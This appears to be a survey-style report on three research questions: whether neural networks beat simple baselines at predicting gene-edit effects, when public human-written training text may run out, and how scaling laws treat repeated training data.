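Here Y is the activity of each measured gene after each edit, and b is the average. Each row of G describes a measured gene with ten numbers, and each row of P does the same for an edited gene. W holds the 100 weights that combine them. On three datasets, no network consistently beat the linear model or the average.

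Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then put the networks' own descriptions of genes into the linear model. With descriptions from scGPT or scFoundation, the linear model beat the average but did not consistently beat the version that used only the training data. A linear model whose descriptions of the edited genes came from edits in another cell line consistently beat every other method. Pretraining therefore helped when the data contained edits, but very little when it contained only unedited cells.

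The study used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, and mostly default settings. But the researchers asked the models' developers to check their code, and other teams have reached similar results. *Systema*, for example, reports that simple averages performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets.

### Whether the scores reward the average

The main reply is that the scoring was at fault. *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) identified two problems with the usual measures.

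Many gene edits disturb a cell in much the same way, so a method can achieve a high correlation by always predicting the average effect. Suppose the average edit changes four genes by +2, +2, −2 and −2, and a particular edit changes them by +3, +2, −2 and −2. The correlation between the two lists is 0.99, even though the average misses the larger change in the first gene, which is the only effect specific to that edit.

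Most edits affect few genes, so thousands of unaffected genes dominate an ordinary average of errors. Mejia and colleagues showed this by using half the cells with a given edit to predict the other half. In one dataset, this real measurement scored worse on ordinary squared error than the overall average did, because the measurement was noisier.

They proposed giving more weight to genes that respond unusually to each edit, and measuring changes from the average edited cell instead of from unedited cells. On their weighted score, a perfect prediction gets 1 and predicting the average gets zero or less. When they also trained GEARS to reduce the weighted error, its median score on pairs rose from −0.068 to 0.555. The gain was smaller for genes never edited in training, where GEARS beat the average only on the 5% of edits that affected the most genes.

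*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* extends the argument to 14 datasets and 13 measures. On the measures it classes as well calibrated, neural networks beat linear baselines and those that predict the average or the unedited cells, but they beat the additive baseline only in some cases.

This reply weakens the result for single edits more than the result for pairs. The additive baseline uses the measured effects of the two genes instead of predicting the average, so a score that rewards predicting the average can't explain why it won. Mejia and colleagues did not include this baseline in their test of the retrained GEARS.

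The new measures have drawbacks too. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, point out that a score restricted to the most affected genes contains no negative examples, so it doesn't penalize a model for predicting false changes in other genes. Weighting all genes reduces this problem, but the penalty for false positives is still small. Results also depend on the mix of edits tested. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* finds that simple baselines nearly solve about 40% of test cases, while others contain reproducible effects that remain unexplained.

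### Two public contests

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, has run two contests to predict unpublished measurements. For the first, it measured the effects of 300 edits in about 300,000 embryonic stem cells. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines, and that almost all did worse than the baseline on average absolute error. The winning team found that purely neural approaches did not reliably beat statistical ones, and then combined a pretrained network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene responds to any edit. According to Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025), a regression method first described in 1970 led for a while and finished 15th of more than 300 final entries.

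Scoring was again a problem. Enlarging all the predicted changes could raise one of the three scores, and *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) describes cases in which transformed random data outscored the top models.

The 2026 contest used six measures and a different task. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that entrants saw only unedited cells from each new cell line but could train on any outside data. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that teams that reused measurements did best. Other laboratories had already made nearly all of the 300 edits in other cell lines, and the top five teams adjusted those measured effects to suit the new cells.

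Illumina, a maker of DNA sequencers, won with a score of 0.44. It used statistical methods for weighing conflicting experiments and its own very large collection of edited cells. Two independent researchers came second with 0.33. They reconciled 222 public datasets and used no pretrained foundation model. The third-placed team combined the output of a large foundation model, trained on more than 37 million cells, with measured effects and a statistical correction.

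Even the best entries missed much of what distinguishes one cell type from another. The leading models' predictions for the same edit in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the real responses. An adviser to the Arc Institute said the models did not yet add much to a direct measurement from another cell line.

### The position in late 2026

The strongest evidence for neural models comes from *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026). CellGemma is a Google DeepMind language model for gene activity, trained first on 564 million cells and then on data covering 15,905 edits, drugs and other treatments in 235 cell lines. Across 32 tests, it recovered 49% of the signal that could be recovered given the noise in the measurements. Predicting the average response recovered 33%, and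 the best earlier model of similar breadth recovered 31%.

The lead was smaller for gene edits than for most drug tests. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured changes.

| Test | CellGemma | Average response |
|---|---|---|
| New gene, K562 cells | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| New gene, RPE1 cells | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| New gene, Arc's 2025 stem cells | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Pair, both genes edited singly in training | 0.74 | 0.53 |
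| Pair, one gene edited singly in training | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Pair, neither gene edited in training | 0.55 | 0.49 |

CellGemma's largest gain was on pairs of edits whose individual effects were known. The additive baseline is strongest on these pairs, but it was not among the eight competing methods. CellGemma also predicts how far each gene departs from the average response, so it builds on the simple method of predicting the average instead of replacing it.

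In other comparisons, stronger simple methods still beat neural networks. Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, compared eight methods, all with default settings, on six datasets. A random forest that used genes' known functions as input did best overall, ahead of GEARS and another neural model. The same forest with scFoundation's gene descriptions came second, so pretraining was useful even though the final predictor was not a network. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) reports that, in tests on a new cell line, a linear model that used written descriptions of genes reached a correlation of 0.515, compared with 0.460 for the best deep network.

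Whether neural networks beat other methods also depends on the measure. *OCCAM* (2026) presents a network that was better than every simple baseline at telling edits apart. But on stem cells, that network and four others had at least ten times the absolute error of predicting no change. Networks can now do better than predicting the average on several measures, but they have not consistently beaten the best simple methods.

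### Many cells, few edits

The number of cells makes these datasets look much larger than they are. Panagopoulos and colleagues give these figures for four of them:

| Dataset | Edited cells | Distinct edits | Average cells per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| K562 | 299,694 | 2,057 | 146 |
| HepG2 | 140,497 | 2,393 | 59 |
| Arc's 2025 stem cells | 183,097 | 150 | 1,221 |
| Adamson | 44,340 | 86 | 516 |

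Arc's dataset has more cells than the HepG2 dataset but only a sixteenth as many edits. Measuring a thousand cells with the same edit gives a precise estimate of that edit's effect, but little information about the effect of editing another gene.

A linear model shows how much this matters. Suppose it describes each edited gene by p numbers and learns from K edits with n cells each. Averaging the cells gives one observation per edit. That observation differs from the model's best possible prediction for two reasons: the description doesn't capture everything about the gene (variance u), and cells vary (variance v, which averaging reduces to v/n). If K is much larger than p, the extra error on a new edit that comes from having limited data is roughly

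extra error = p × (u + v/n) / K

With p = 10, u = 1 and v = 9:

| Edits (K) | Cells per edit (n) | Total cells | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.101 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.011 |

Collecting ten times as many cells per edit lowers the extra error by about 7%, while testing ten times as many edits lowers it by 90%. Both approaches produce the same total number of cells, but the first leaves about nine times as much extra error as the second.

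A dataset's size has to be counted in the units the model must generalise across. For predictions about a new gene, the relevant count is the number of edits. For predictions about a new cell type, as in the 2026 contest, it is the number of cell types, so CellGemma's 564 million cells count as only 235 cell lines. Weather archives similarly contain trillions of numbers but only a few dozen winters.

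More cells help when noise is the main problem. In the example, raising n from 9 to 100 would nearly halve the extra error. Many real edits have weak effects. Wang and colleagues note that repeated experiments often agree only modestly on these effects, which limits how well any model can score.

Pretraining on unedited cells adds examples without adding edits, and it may also teach a network which genes are active together instead of which genes affect which. If gene A switches on both B and C, then B and C rise and fall together, and the network can learn to predict one from the other. But switching off B would leave C unchanged, as data from edits would show. This would explain why Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues gained little from data on unedited cells and more from data on edits in another cell line.

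The number of genes limits how far more data can settle whether neural models beat other methods. For single edits in one cell type, the training set can have at most about 20,000 distinct examples, one per gene, and a laboratory that had measured them all would have nothing left to predict. Larger datasets have to come from drugs, new cell types and edits to pairs of genes, where an effect measured in one setting may not carry over to another.

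## How much text is left to train on

Under the scaling laws, larger language models need more training text, but the amount people have written is limited. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) at the research group Epoch AI made the best-known forecast of when developers will have used all public human-written text. In a 2024 revision, they estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens and predicted that the largest training sets would reach that size between 2026 and 2032. That period has begun, so the forecast can now be compared with what developers report.

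### Sizing the stock

The estimate starts with the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list. Villalobos and colleagues multiplied three numbers:

- The index has about 250 billion pages. They inferred this from 100 words, comparing how common each word is in a sample of web pages with the number of results Google reports for it. If a word appears on 1% of the sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index has about 250 billion pages.
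- An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text. This figure comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.
- Each token takes up about four bytes.

These middle values give about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each number gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The page count is the weakest of the three numbers. Its range runs from 100 billion to 1,200 billion, and Google's ordinary search page shows about half as many results as the service used for the count.

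Two adjustments turn the raw total into an estimate of usable text. Much web text is too poor to help a model, and filtering experiments suggested that 10% to 40% of web text is worth using once duplicates are removed. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, though each repetition helps less. Experiments suggested that repetition could help as much as having 3 to 15 times more text. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the top of that range to 5, because reaching 15 would take far more passes than developers normally make.

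If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition multiplies its value by four, 510 trillion tokens amount to about 400 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) published an estimate of about 300 trillion, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Most of this total comes from repetition, and probably 100 trillion or fewer different tokens are worth training on.

The 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. (PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* gives the original date as 2026.) It assumed that high-quality data was an even mix of web text and curated collections such as books and scientific papers, which came to about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could do better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that repeating data in training does little harm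 raised it by another factor of two to five. Neither increase came from finding more text, so the stock of usable text depends on training methods as well as the size of the web.

### When demand would reach the stock

In early 2024, the largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues projected their growth in two ways and gave the results equal weight. One projection continued the past trend, in which datasets grew 2.4-fold per year. The other started from a forecast of training compute and assumed 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Substituting N = D/20 into C = 6 × N × D gives

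D = √(20 × C / 6)

A run of 5 × 10^28 operations would therefore use about 400 trillion tokens. They expected a run of that size in 2028. Their median estimate for when the stock of text would be used up was also 2028, with an 80% chance that it would happen between 2026 and 2032.

Many developers train models on well over 20 tokens per parameter to reduce the cost of running them. At five times that ratio, they would use up the stock of text by 2027, and at 100 times, by 2025.

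If demand keeps growing 2.4-fold per year, the date the stock runs out is much less uncertain than its size. Doubling the stock would delay exhaustion by less than ten months, and a stock ten times as large would last only 2.6 years longer.

### Training sets in 2026

Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026) collected the first four totals in the table from developers' reports. The others come from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*.

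| Model | Year | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| Qwen 3 | 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 30.5 trillion, about half of them mixed text and images |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 2026 | 48 trillion, including images and sound |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | more than 32 trillion |
| LongCat-2.0 | 2026 | more than 35 trillion |

If training sets grew 2.4-fold per year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would reach 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Qwen 3 was above that projection in 2025, but the 2026 models in the table are below it. Epoch AI's list of training sets, which runs to August 2025, shows faster growth for language models, at 3.7-fold per year since 2010. These recent models have not kept up with that trend.

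MiMo-V2.5's 48 trillion tokens are about a sixth of the estimated stock of 300 trillion. At 2.4-fold growth per year, the largest published training set would reach the size of the stock around the middle of 2028. The increase from Qwen 3 to MiMo-V2.5 was only about a third in a year, and at that rate the largest set would not reach that size until 2032. Nothing in these totals suggests that developers used up the stock in 2025, which the projection with 100 times the usual ratio implied they would.

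MiniMax may be much further along. It reports that it can scale its training data to around 100 trillion tokens after rebuilding how it prepares interleaved text and images, but it doesn't make clear whether its M3 model trained on that much.

Token counts are an imperfect measure of how much human text developers have used, for several reasons:

- The models in the table all have parameters that anyone can download. Developers of the most capable closed models often keep the size of their datasets secret, and Villalobos and colleagues had to leave GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their trend for that reason.
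- A total can include repeated text and text written by other models. Tramel reports that the makers of Trinity Large, which trained on 17 trillion tokens, generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for its dataset.
- Developers divide text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) estimates that its model's 12.5 trillion tokens would count as more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers it tested.
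- A smaller total does not necessarily mean a shortage. According to The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo-V2.5 Pro model under MIT license, topping benchmarks*, Xiaomi trained the larger Pro version of MiMo-V2.5 on 27 trillion tokens, far fewer than the smaller version.

Developers' documentation rarely resolves these problems. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked 41 entries for openly available models, some covering several versions. Of these, 37 gave the size of the training data in enough detail to meet the paper's criteria, but only three gave the mix of subjects and two the mix of languages.

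Data Stewards' *AI summer, data winter* reports that the AI Index Report 2026, an annual survey of the field, still cites projections that training text will run out between 2026 and 2032.

### Whether the open web is used up

Yang Hongxia, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thinks no openly crawlable public web data is left to train on. According to 凤凰网's *杨红霞：为什么“AI大力出奇迹”失效？* (2026), Yang told a forum in September that this is why people discuss scaling laws less, although the laws still hold. Yang proposes merging thousands of specialised models, each trained on good local data, into one general model. Yang founded an AI company, InfiX.ai, so this view may not be disinterested.

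Yang's claim and the estimate of 300 trillion tokens may refer to different collections, which would explain why they seem to conflict. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl, the source of most open web datasets, contains about 130 trillion raw tokens. If 10% to 40% of that is usable, it contains 13 to 52 trillion tokens of good text before any repetition. The 300 trillion estimate also counts repetition and pages that Common Crawl has not collected. The training sets in the table fall within the 13 to 52 trillion range, so developers may have used most of the good text that is easy to get. The published totals can't confirm this, because they rarely show how much of the training data was new human text.

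### Text and other data outside the estimate

**Private text.** The 300 trillion tokens exclude private messages and most posts on closed platforms. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms and messaging apps each have around 1,000 trillion tokens, to within about a factor of ten. Adding both would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half at the growth they forecast. They doubt that developers will use much of this text, because training on private messages would seriously violate people's privacy, the text is probably of lower quality, and competing companies hold different parts of it.

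They put the world's images at about 300 trillion tokens and its video at 1,350 trillion, and conclude that neither would change the date much. This depends on counting an image, or a second of video, as 30 tokens, a compromise between an estimate of about three and the hundreds that image-processing networks often use. At 300 tokens per second, the video total would be ten times as large.

Transcribed speech adds less. People upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube each year. Even if someone spoke at 150 words a minute throughout, ten years of uploads would yield only about 30 trillion tokens. Removing music, duplicates and poor material would reduce that total.

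People keep writing, but the indexed web grows slowly. Villalobos and colleagues assume it grows by 0% to 10% a year, partly because old pages disappear as new ones arrive. If it grew by 20% a year instead of 10% for a decade, the stock of text would be about 2.4 times as large, enough for one more year of growth in demand. Paying people to write would not help much either. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

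The estimate counts indexed pages whether or not their owners allow AI developers to use them. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that publishers are adding bans on AI training. If bans removed half of the usable text, it would run out less than ten months earlier if training data grew 2.4-fold a year, but more than two years earlier at the slower growth rate between Qwen 3 and MiMo-V2.5. Licences could restore access to some of that text and add archives that search engines do not list. They would also make text more expensive, though Villalobos and colleagues see strong arguments for paying the people who created it.

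The amount of text available varies widely by language. Stan reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese. If the same share applied to usable text, about 4 trillion of the world's 300 trillion tokens would be Chinese. Much other Chinese writing is on platforms such as WeChat, which do not share data with outside developers. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build checked training datasets by 2028 for fields including manufacturing, health care and finance.

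English makes up about 45% of Common Crawl's pages, but one survey put its share of the web at 20%. If the lower figure is right, Common Crawl may underrepresent other languages, and the total stock of text could be up to 2.25 times as large. A model that runs short of text in one language can still learn from text in others. Qwen 3 trained on text in 119 languages, and Hindi text may have improved translation into Bhojpuri. But text in other languages is a poor substitute for local knowledge recorded only in Chinese.

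### What more text would buy

The data term of the Chinchilla formula, B/D^β, roughly estimates how much a model would gain from the remaining text. The table compares training on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Llama 3.1 was trained on, with training on 300 trillion. It shows results for both the original constants from Hoffmann and colleagues and the 2024 refit by Besiroglu and colleagues.

| Training text | Data term, original constants | Data term, refit |
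|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens | 0.084 | 0.032 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| Reduction in loss | 0.048 | 0.021 |

Twenty times as much text lowers the loss by about 0.05 with the original constants but only about 0.02 with the refit. The refit's loss floor is 0.13 higher, so extra text has less loss to remove. Its data term also falls faster, so most of the gain comes before 15 trillion tokens. Rounding in the published constants accounts for a little under a quarter of the difference between the two reductions. With the unrounded exponent, the original formula gives a reduction of 0.042.

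The runs behind both fits used at most 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the 15 trillion that is the smaller amount in the table. At that scale, a steep curve with a high floor is hard to tell apart from a shallow curve with a low floor. The calculation also assumes that the extra text is as useful as the first 15 trillion tokens, which is unlikely if developers used the best text first.

Even a 0.02 reduction in loss can matter. By either set of constants, it is about four-fifths of the difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on the MMLU exam questions. The same reduction might be worth more or less to a stronger model. Loss is also an average over all tokens, many of which are easy to predict, such as the end of a common word. The whole reduction could come from one token in 50, and those could be the tokens that determine whether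 an answer is right. The loss on those tokens would then fall by 1, and the model would give the correct token 2.7 times as much probability.

The two fits also disagree on whether a larger model could make up for missing text. By the original constants, a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has a size term of 0.046. Making it infinitely large would therefore lower the loss by 0.046, slightly less than training it on 300 trillion tokens would. By the refit, a model about six times as large, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, would match the gain from the extra text. Training it would take less than a third of the compute needed to train the smaller model on 300 trillion tokens, but it would cost about six times as much to run.

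## Training repeatedly on the same text

Most of the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens comes from repetition, so its size depends on how much a repeated token improves a model. A model that uses plain phrase counts gains nothing from repetition, because doubling the text doubles every count and leaves the ratios unchanged. A neural network can improve because each pass adjusts its parameters further, but the improvement shrinks with each pass, and more repetition can eventually make the network worse.

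### How a network memorises

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Mrs Okafor of 14 Hill Road bought a blue kettle". In early passes, a network mostly learns general patterns, such as that an object tends to follow "bought". After many passes, it can lower its training loss further by linking "14 Hill Road" to "blue kettle", which doesn't help it predict any other text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues proved for a simplified model that ordinary training can minimise training loss by relying almost entirely on clues like the address.

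When a model trains repeatedly on the same text, its training loss keeps falling, while its loss on new text levels off and may then rise. Repeating even a small part of the data can hurt the model. Danny Hernandez and colleagues found in 2022 that repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model significantly worse.

### Four passes are nearly as good as new text

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues made the first large set of measurements of training repeatedly on a whole dataset. They trained more than 400 transformers with 10 million to 8.7 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens including repeats. In one set of runs, they fixed the model size and the total number of tokens and varied how many of those tokens were unique.

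Their largest model's loss was only 0.5% higher after four epochs on 44 billion tokens than after one epoch on 178 billion. They also trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens each, counting repeats, and evaluated them on 19 language tests, scored so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100. The average score was 22.1 after one epoch and 22.8 after four, a difference within the noise, but it fell to 20.6 after 14 epochs and 15.2 after 44.

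They summarised the falling value of repeated text in a formula:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repetitions, which is one less than the number of epochs. D′ is the amount of new text that would be as useful as the repeated text, and it replaces D in the Chinchilla loss formula. The fitted constant R* is about 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. However many passes a developer makes, the text is never worth more than about 16.4 times as much new text.

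The table applies this to 100 billion unique tokens. The last two columns show the part of the loss that comes from limited data.

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Worth in new tokens | Data term, repeated text | Data term, all new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 0.122 | 0.119 |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 0.085 | 0.073 |
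| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.52 trillion | 0.075 | 0.053 |
| No limit | – | 1.64 trillion | 0.073 | 0 |

Training for four epochs on the same text gives a loss only 0.003 higher than training on four times as much new text. Going from 16 epochs to 40 takes 2.5 times the compute but lowers the loss by only 0.01.

The formula also discounts parameters beyond the number that suits the unique text, which is about 5 billion in this example. These extra parameters lose value faster than repeated tokens, with a constant of 5.3 compared with 15.4 for the tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore advised spending extra compute mainly on more epochs. With 25 billion unique tokens, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla formula recommends reached a lower loss for the same compute.

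Computer code can also supplement a limited text collection. Replacing up to half of the text with Python code did not lower the average score on the language tests. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest doubling a dataset with code and then training for four epochs, which they expect to work as well as having eight times as much unique data.

The benefit of repeating data is similarly limited outside language. *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026), which studies networks that identify particles from the debris of collisions, reports that training on repeated data took roughly ten times as much compute as training on new data to reach the same loss.

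### Fixed text and plentiful compute

The formula from 2023 can't describe a rising loss. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise in some models, including ones trained for 44 epochs, but left most of these runs out of the fit because a developer could stop training earlier. Researchers have since studied how a developer should use the compute left over from stopping early.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for the lowest loss they could reach with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With common settings, training for too many epochs raised the loss, and so did using too many parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million. They then made three changes.

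The first was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up, so one that helps with only a single sentence tends to shrink. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but the best values here were 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting, for the two largest models. With this change, larger models did better again, at least up to 1.4 billion parameters.

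They also trained several models on the same text, from different random starting points and with the examples in different orders, and averaged their predictions. According to a theory that Kim and colleagues cite, a single network tends to settle on one of several useful clues, so a group of networks uses more of them. A large group did best when its members were trained with about twice as many epochs and half the weight decay that suited a single model, even though each member then overfitted more. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) also derives stopping times that depend on how many models are averaged, though for a simplified kind of network.

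Running eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one. Kim and colleagues therefore used distillation, in which one model learns from the output of others. They had the eight models generate text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained one new model on the mixture.

| Method, with 200 million unique tokens | Parameters in use | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Common settings, best result | up to 1.4 billion | 3.75 |
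| One model, strong weight decay | 300 million | 3.57 |
| Eight models, averaged | 2.4 billion | 3.32 |
| One model distilled from the eight | 300 million | 3.36 |
| Projected limit, one ever-larger model | unlimited | 3.43 |
| Projected limit, ever more and larger models | unlimited | 3.17 |

The distilled model kept 83% of the gain from averaging and took an eighth of the compute to run. Even distilling a single model into a new one of the same size lowered the loss to about 3.43.

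Kim and colleagues estimate that training with common settings would take 2.29 times as much text to match the projected limit for one model with strong weight decay, and 5.17 times as much to match the limit for many models. The larger figure depends on extending several fitted curves to infinity. Without extrapolating to infinite models, common settings would take 2.09 times as much text to match one model with 1.4 billion parameters, and 3.75 times as much to match five of them.

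They repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect the savings to persist with more, because the fitted curves for all three methods have nearly the same exponent and floor. But the floors range from 1.89 to 1.96, and that 0.07 difference is larger than the whole reduction in loss that the Chinchilla formula predicts from increasing the text from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens. These curves therefore can't show how much the methods would save at that scale.

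In a more practical test, Kim and colleagues continued training a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical text. Eight copies, trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens and then averaged, scored 40.6% on mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained once on 73 billion tokens. Part of this advantage came from smaller batches, which the run on 73 billion tokens did not use. With 4 billion tokens, smaller batches alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%.

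### When another pass does harm

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, wrote the harm into the loss formula. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. Their simplest version is

L = E + A / N^α + B / (U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N / U

The data term counts repeated tokens as if they were new, but each repetition adds a penalty. The penalty increases with model size and decreases with dataset size. P measures how readily a particular training method overfits.

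A fuller version with four constants fits the runs better. Its penalty grows as R^1.675, so each extra pass adds a larger penalty than the one before. The table uses this version for a model with 250 million parameters trained on 200 million unique tokens. The last column comes from a separate fit to runs with weight decay of 1.0 instead of 0.1.

| Epochs | Data term | Penalty | Loss, usual weight decay | Loss, strong weight decay |
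|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 3.30 | 3.33 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 3.21 | 3.20 |
| 12 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 3.27 | 3.17 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 3.41 | 3.18 |

With the usual weight decay, the loss is lowest at about eight epochs, after which the penalty grows faster than the data term falls. Strong weight decay lowers P by about 70%, which makes more passes worthwhile. But it can raise the loss when there is little or no repetition, so a developer with plenty of new text would have no reason to use it.

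Lovelace and colleagues checked the advice by training the models it recommended. With 250 million unique tokens and 10^19 operations, the best plan under the usual weight decay was to train a 3-billion-parameter model for two epochs, which gave a perplexity of 23.1. Under strong weight decay, the best plan was to train a 1-billion-parameter model for six epochs, which gave a perplexity of 20.3.

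Other teams have also seen the loss rise. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports this rise for both general and specialised text. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) models a small specialised collection repeated within a larger mix, using one power law for the falling training loss and another for the growing gap between training and test loss.

The limits on repeating data in pretraining don't apply to every later stage of training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies pretrained models that are then trained on worked solutions to hard problems. For the same number of training steps, many passes over a few examples could beat a single pass over many. In one comparison, repeated training on 200 examples also made a 7-billion-parameter model forget less of what it already knew.

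### More compute, more text or a larger model

Muennighoff and colleagues discounted repeated tokens using one constant, R*, for all models. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, let the discount vary. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion unique tokens. They found that R* falls by about 60% when the model is ten times as large and the number of unique tokens per parameter stays the same. It falls by about as much when a model of fixed size has ten times as many unique tokens.

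Their formula divides training into three regimes. For a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion unique tokens, the fitted constants give these approximate boundaries:

- **Compute-bound.** One epoch gives a loss of 2.71. More passes lower it towards 2.36, so compute is the limit.
- **Data-bound.** At 2.36, further passes achieve nothing. Only new text can lower the loss, towards 2.02.
- **Model-bound.** At 2.02, new text doesn't help either, and only a larger model can do better.

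The first regime narrows as models grow, because repeated tokens help larger models less. By extrapolation, Qin and colleagues recommend four epochs only for models with around 3 billion parameters and about 20 unique tokens per parameter, and fewer epochs for larger models.

A developer who can buy text also needs to know what it is worth paying for. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, offer a formula for this:

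L = E + (L0 − E) × h / (1 + h), where h = a / N^α + b / T^β + c × N^γ / D^δ

T counts all training tokens including repeats, while D counts only unique ones. The three terms of h account for too small a model, too little training and overfitting. When h is large, the formula approaches L0, the loss from guessing. When h is small and the text is plentiful and all new, the formula behaves like the Chinchilla formula.

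If each new token and each arithmetic operation has a price, this becomes a budget problem. The table shows the best plan for one fixed budget as text becomes more expensive.

| Price of a new token, in operations | Parameters | Unique tokens | Epochs | Share of budget spent on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 5.2 billion | 320 billion | 1 | 0% |
| 10^10 (web text) | 4.4 billion | 120 billion | 2.7 | 12% |
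| 10^12 (licensed text) | 1.2 billion | 6.3 billion | 80 | 63% |
| 10^13 (expert work or simulations) | 210 million | 860 million | 1,250 | 86% |

These plans are illustrations, since Bryant and Liu chose the overfitting constants instead of measuring them. The formula has better support, because it gave the best forecasts in 16 of 18 tests. The tests covered five published sets of language-model runs and four small experiments that Bryant and Liu ran on handwritten digits, photographs, fluid flow and children's stories. Training for those four experiments together used about a hundred-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute.

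### Hiding words at random

Some researchers think that masked diffusion models make better use of repeated text than ordinary, or autoregressive, language models. An autoregressive model predicts each token from those before it. A masked diffusion model hides a random share of the tokens in a passage and predicts them from the remaining tokens on both sides. Each pass hides different tokens, so the model has a new prediction task each time it trains on the same passage.

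*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that, with 100 million unique tokens, repeated training lowered the loss by 67% for diffusion models and 48% for ordinary ones. Ordinary models did better at first and fell behind only after many passes over the data. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also reports that, with 10 billion unique tokens of Python code, a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters overtook an ordinary model with matched settings after about 150 passes. Adding noise to the ordinary models' inputs or parameters helped them, but they still did worse than the diffusion models.

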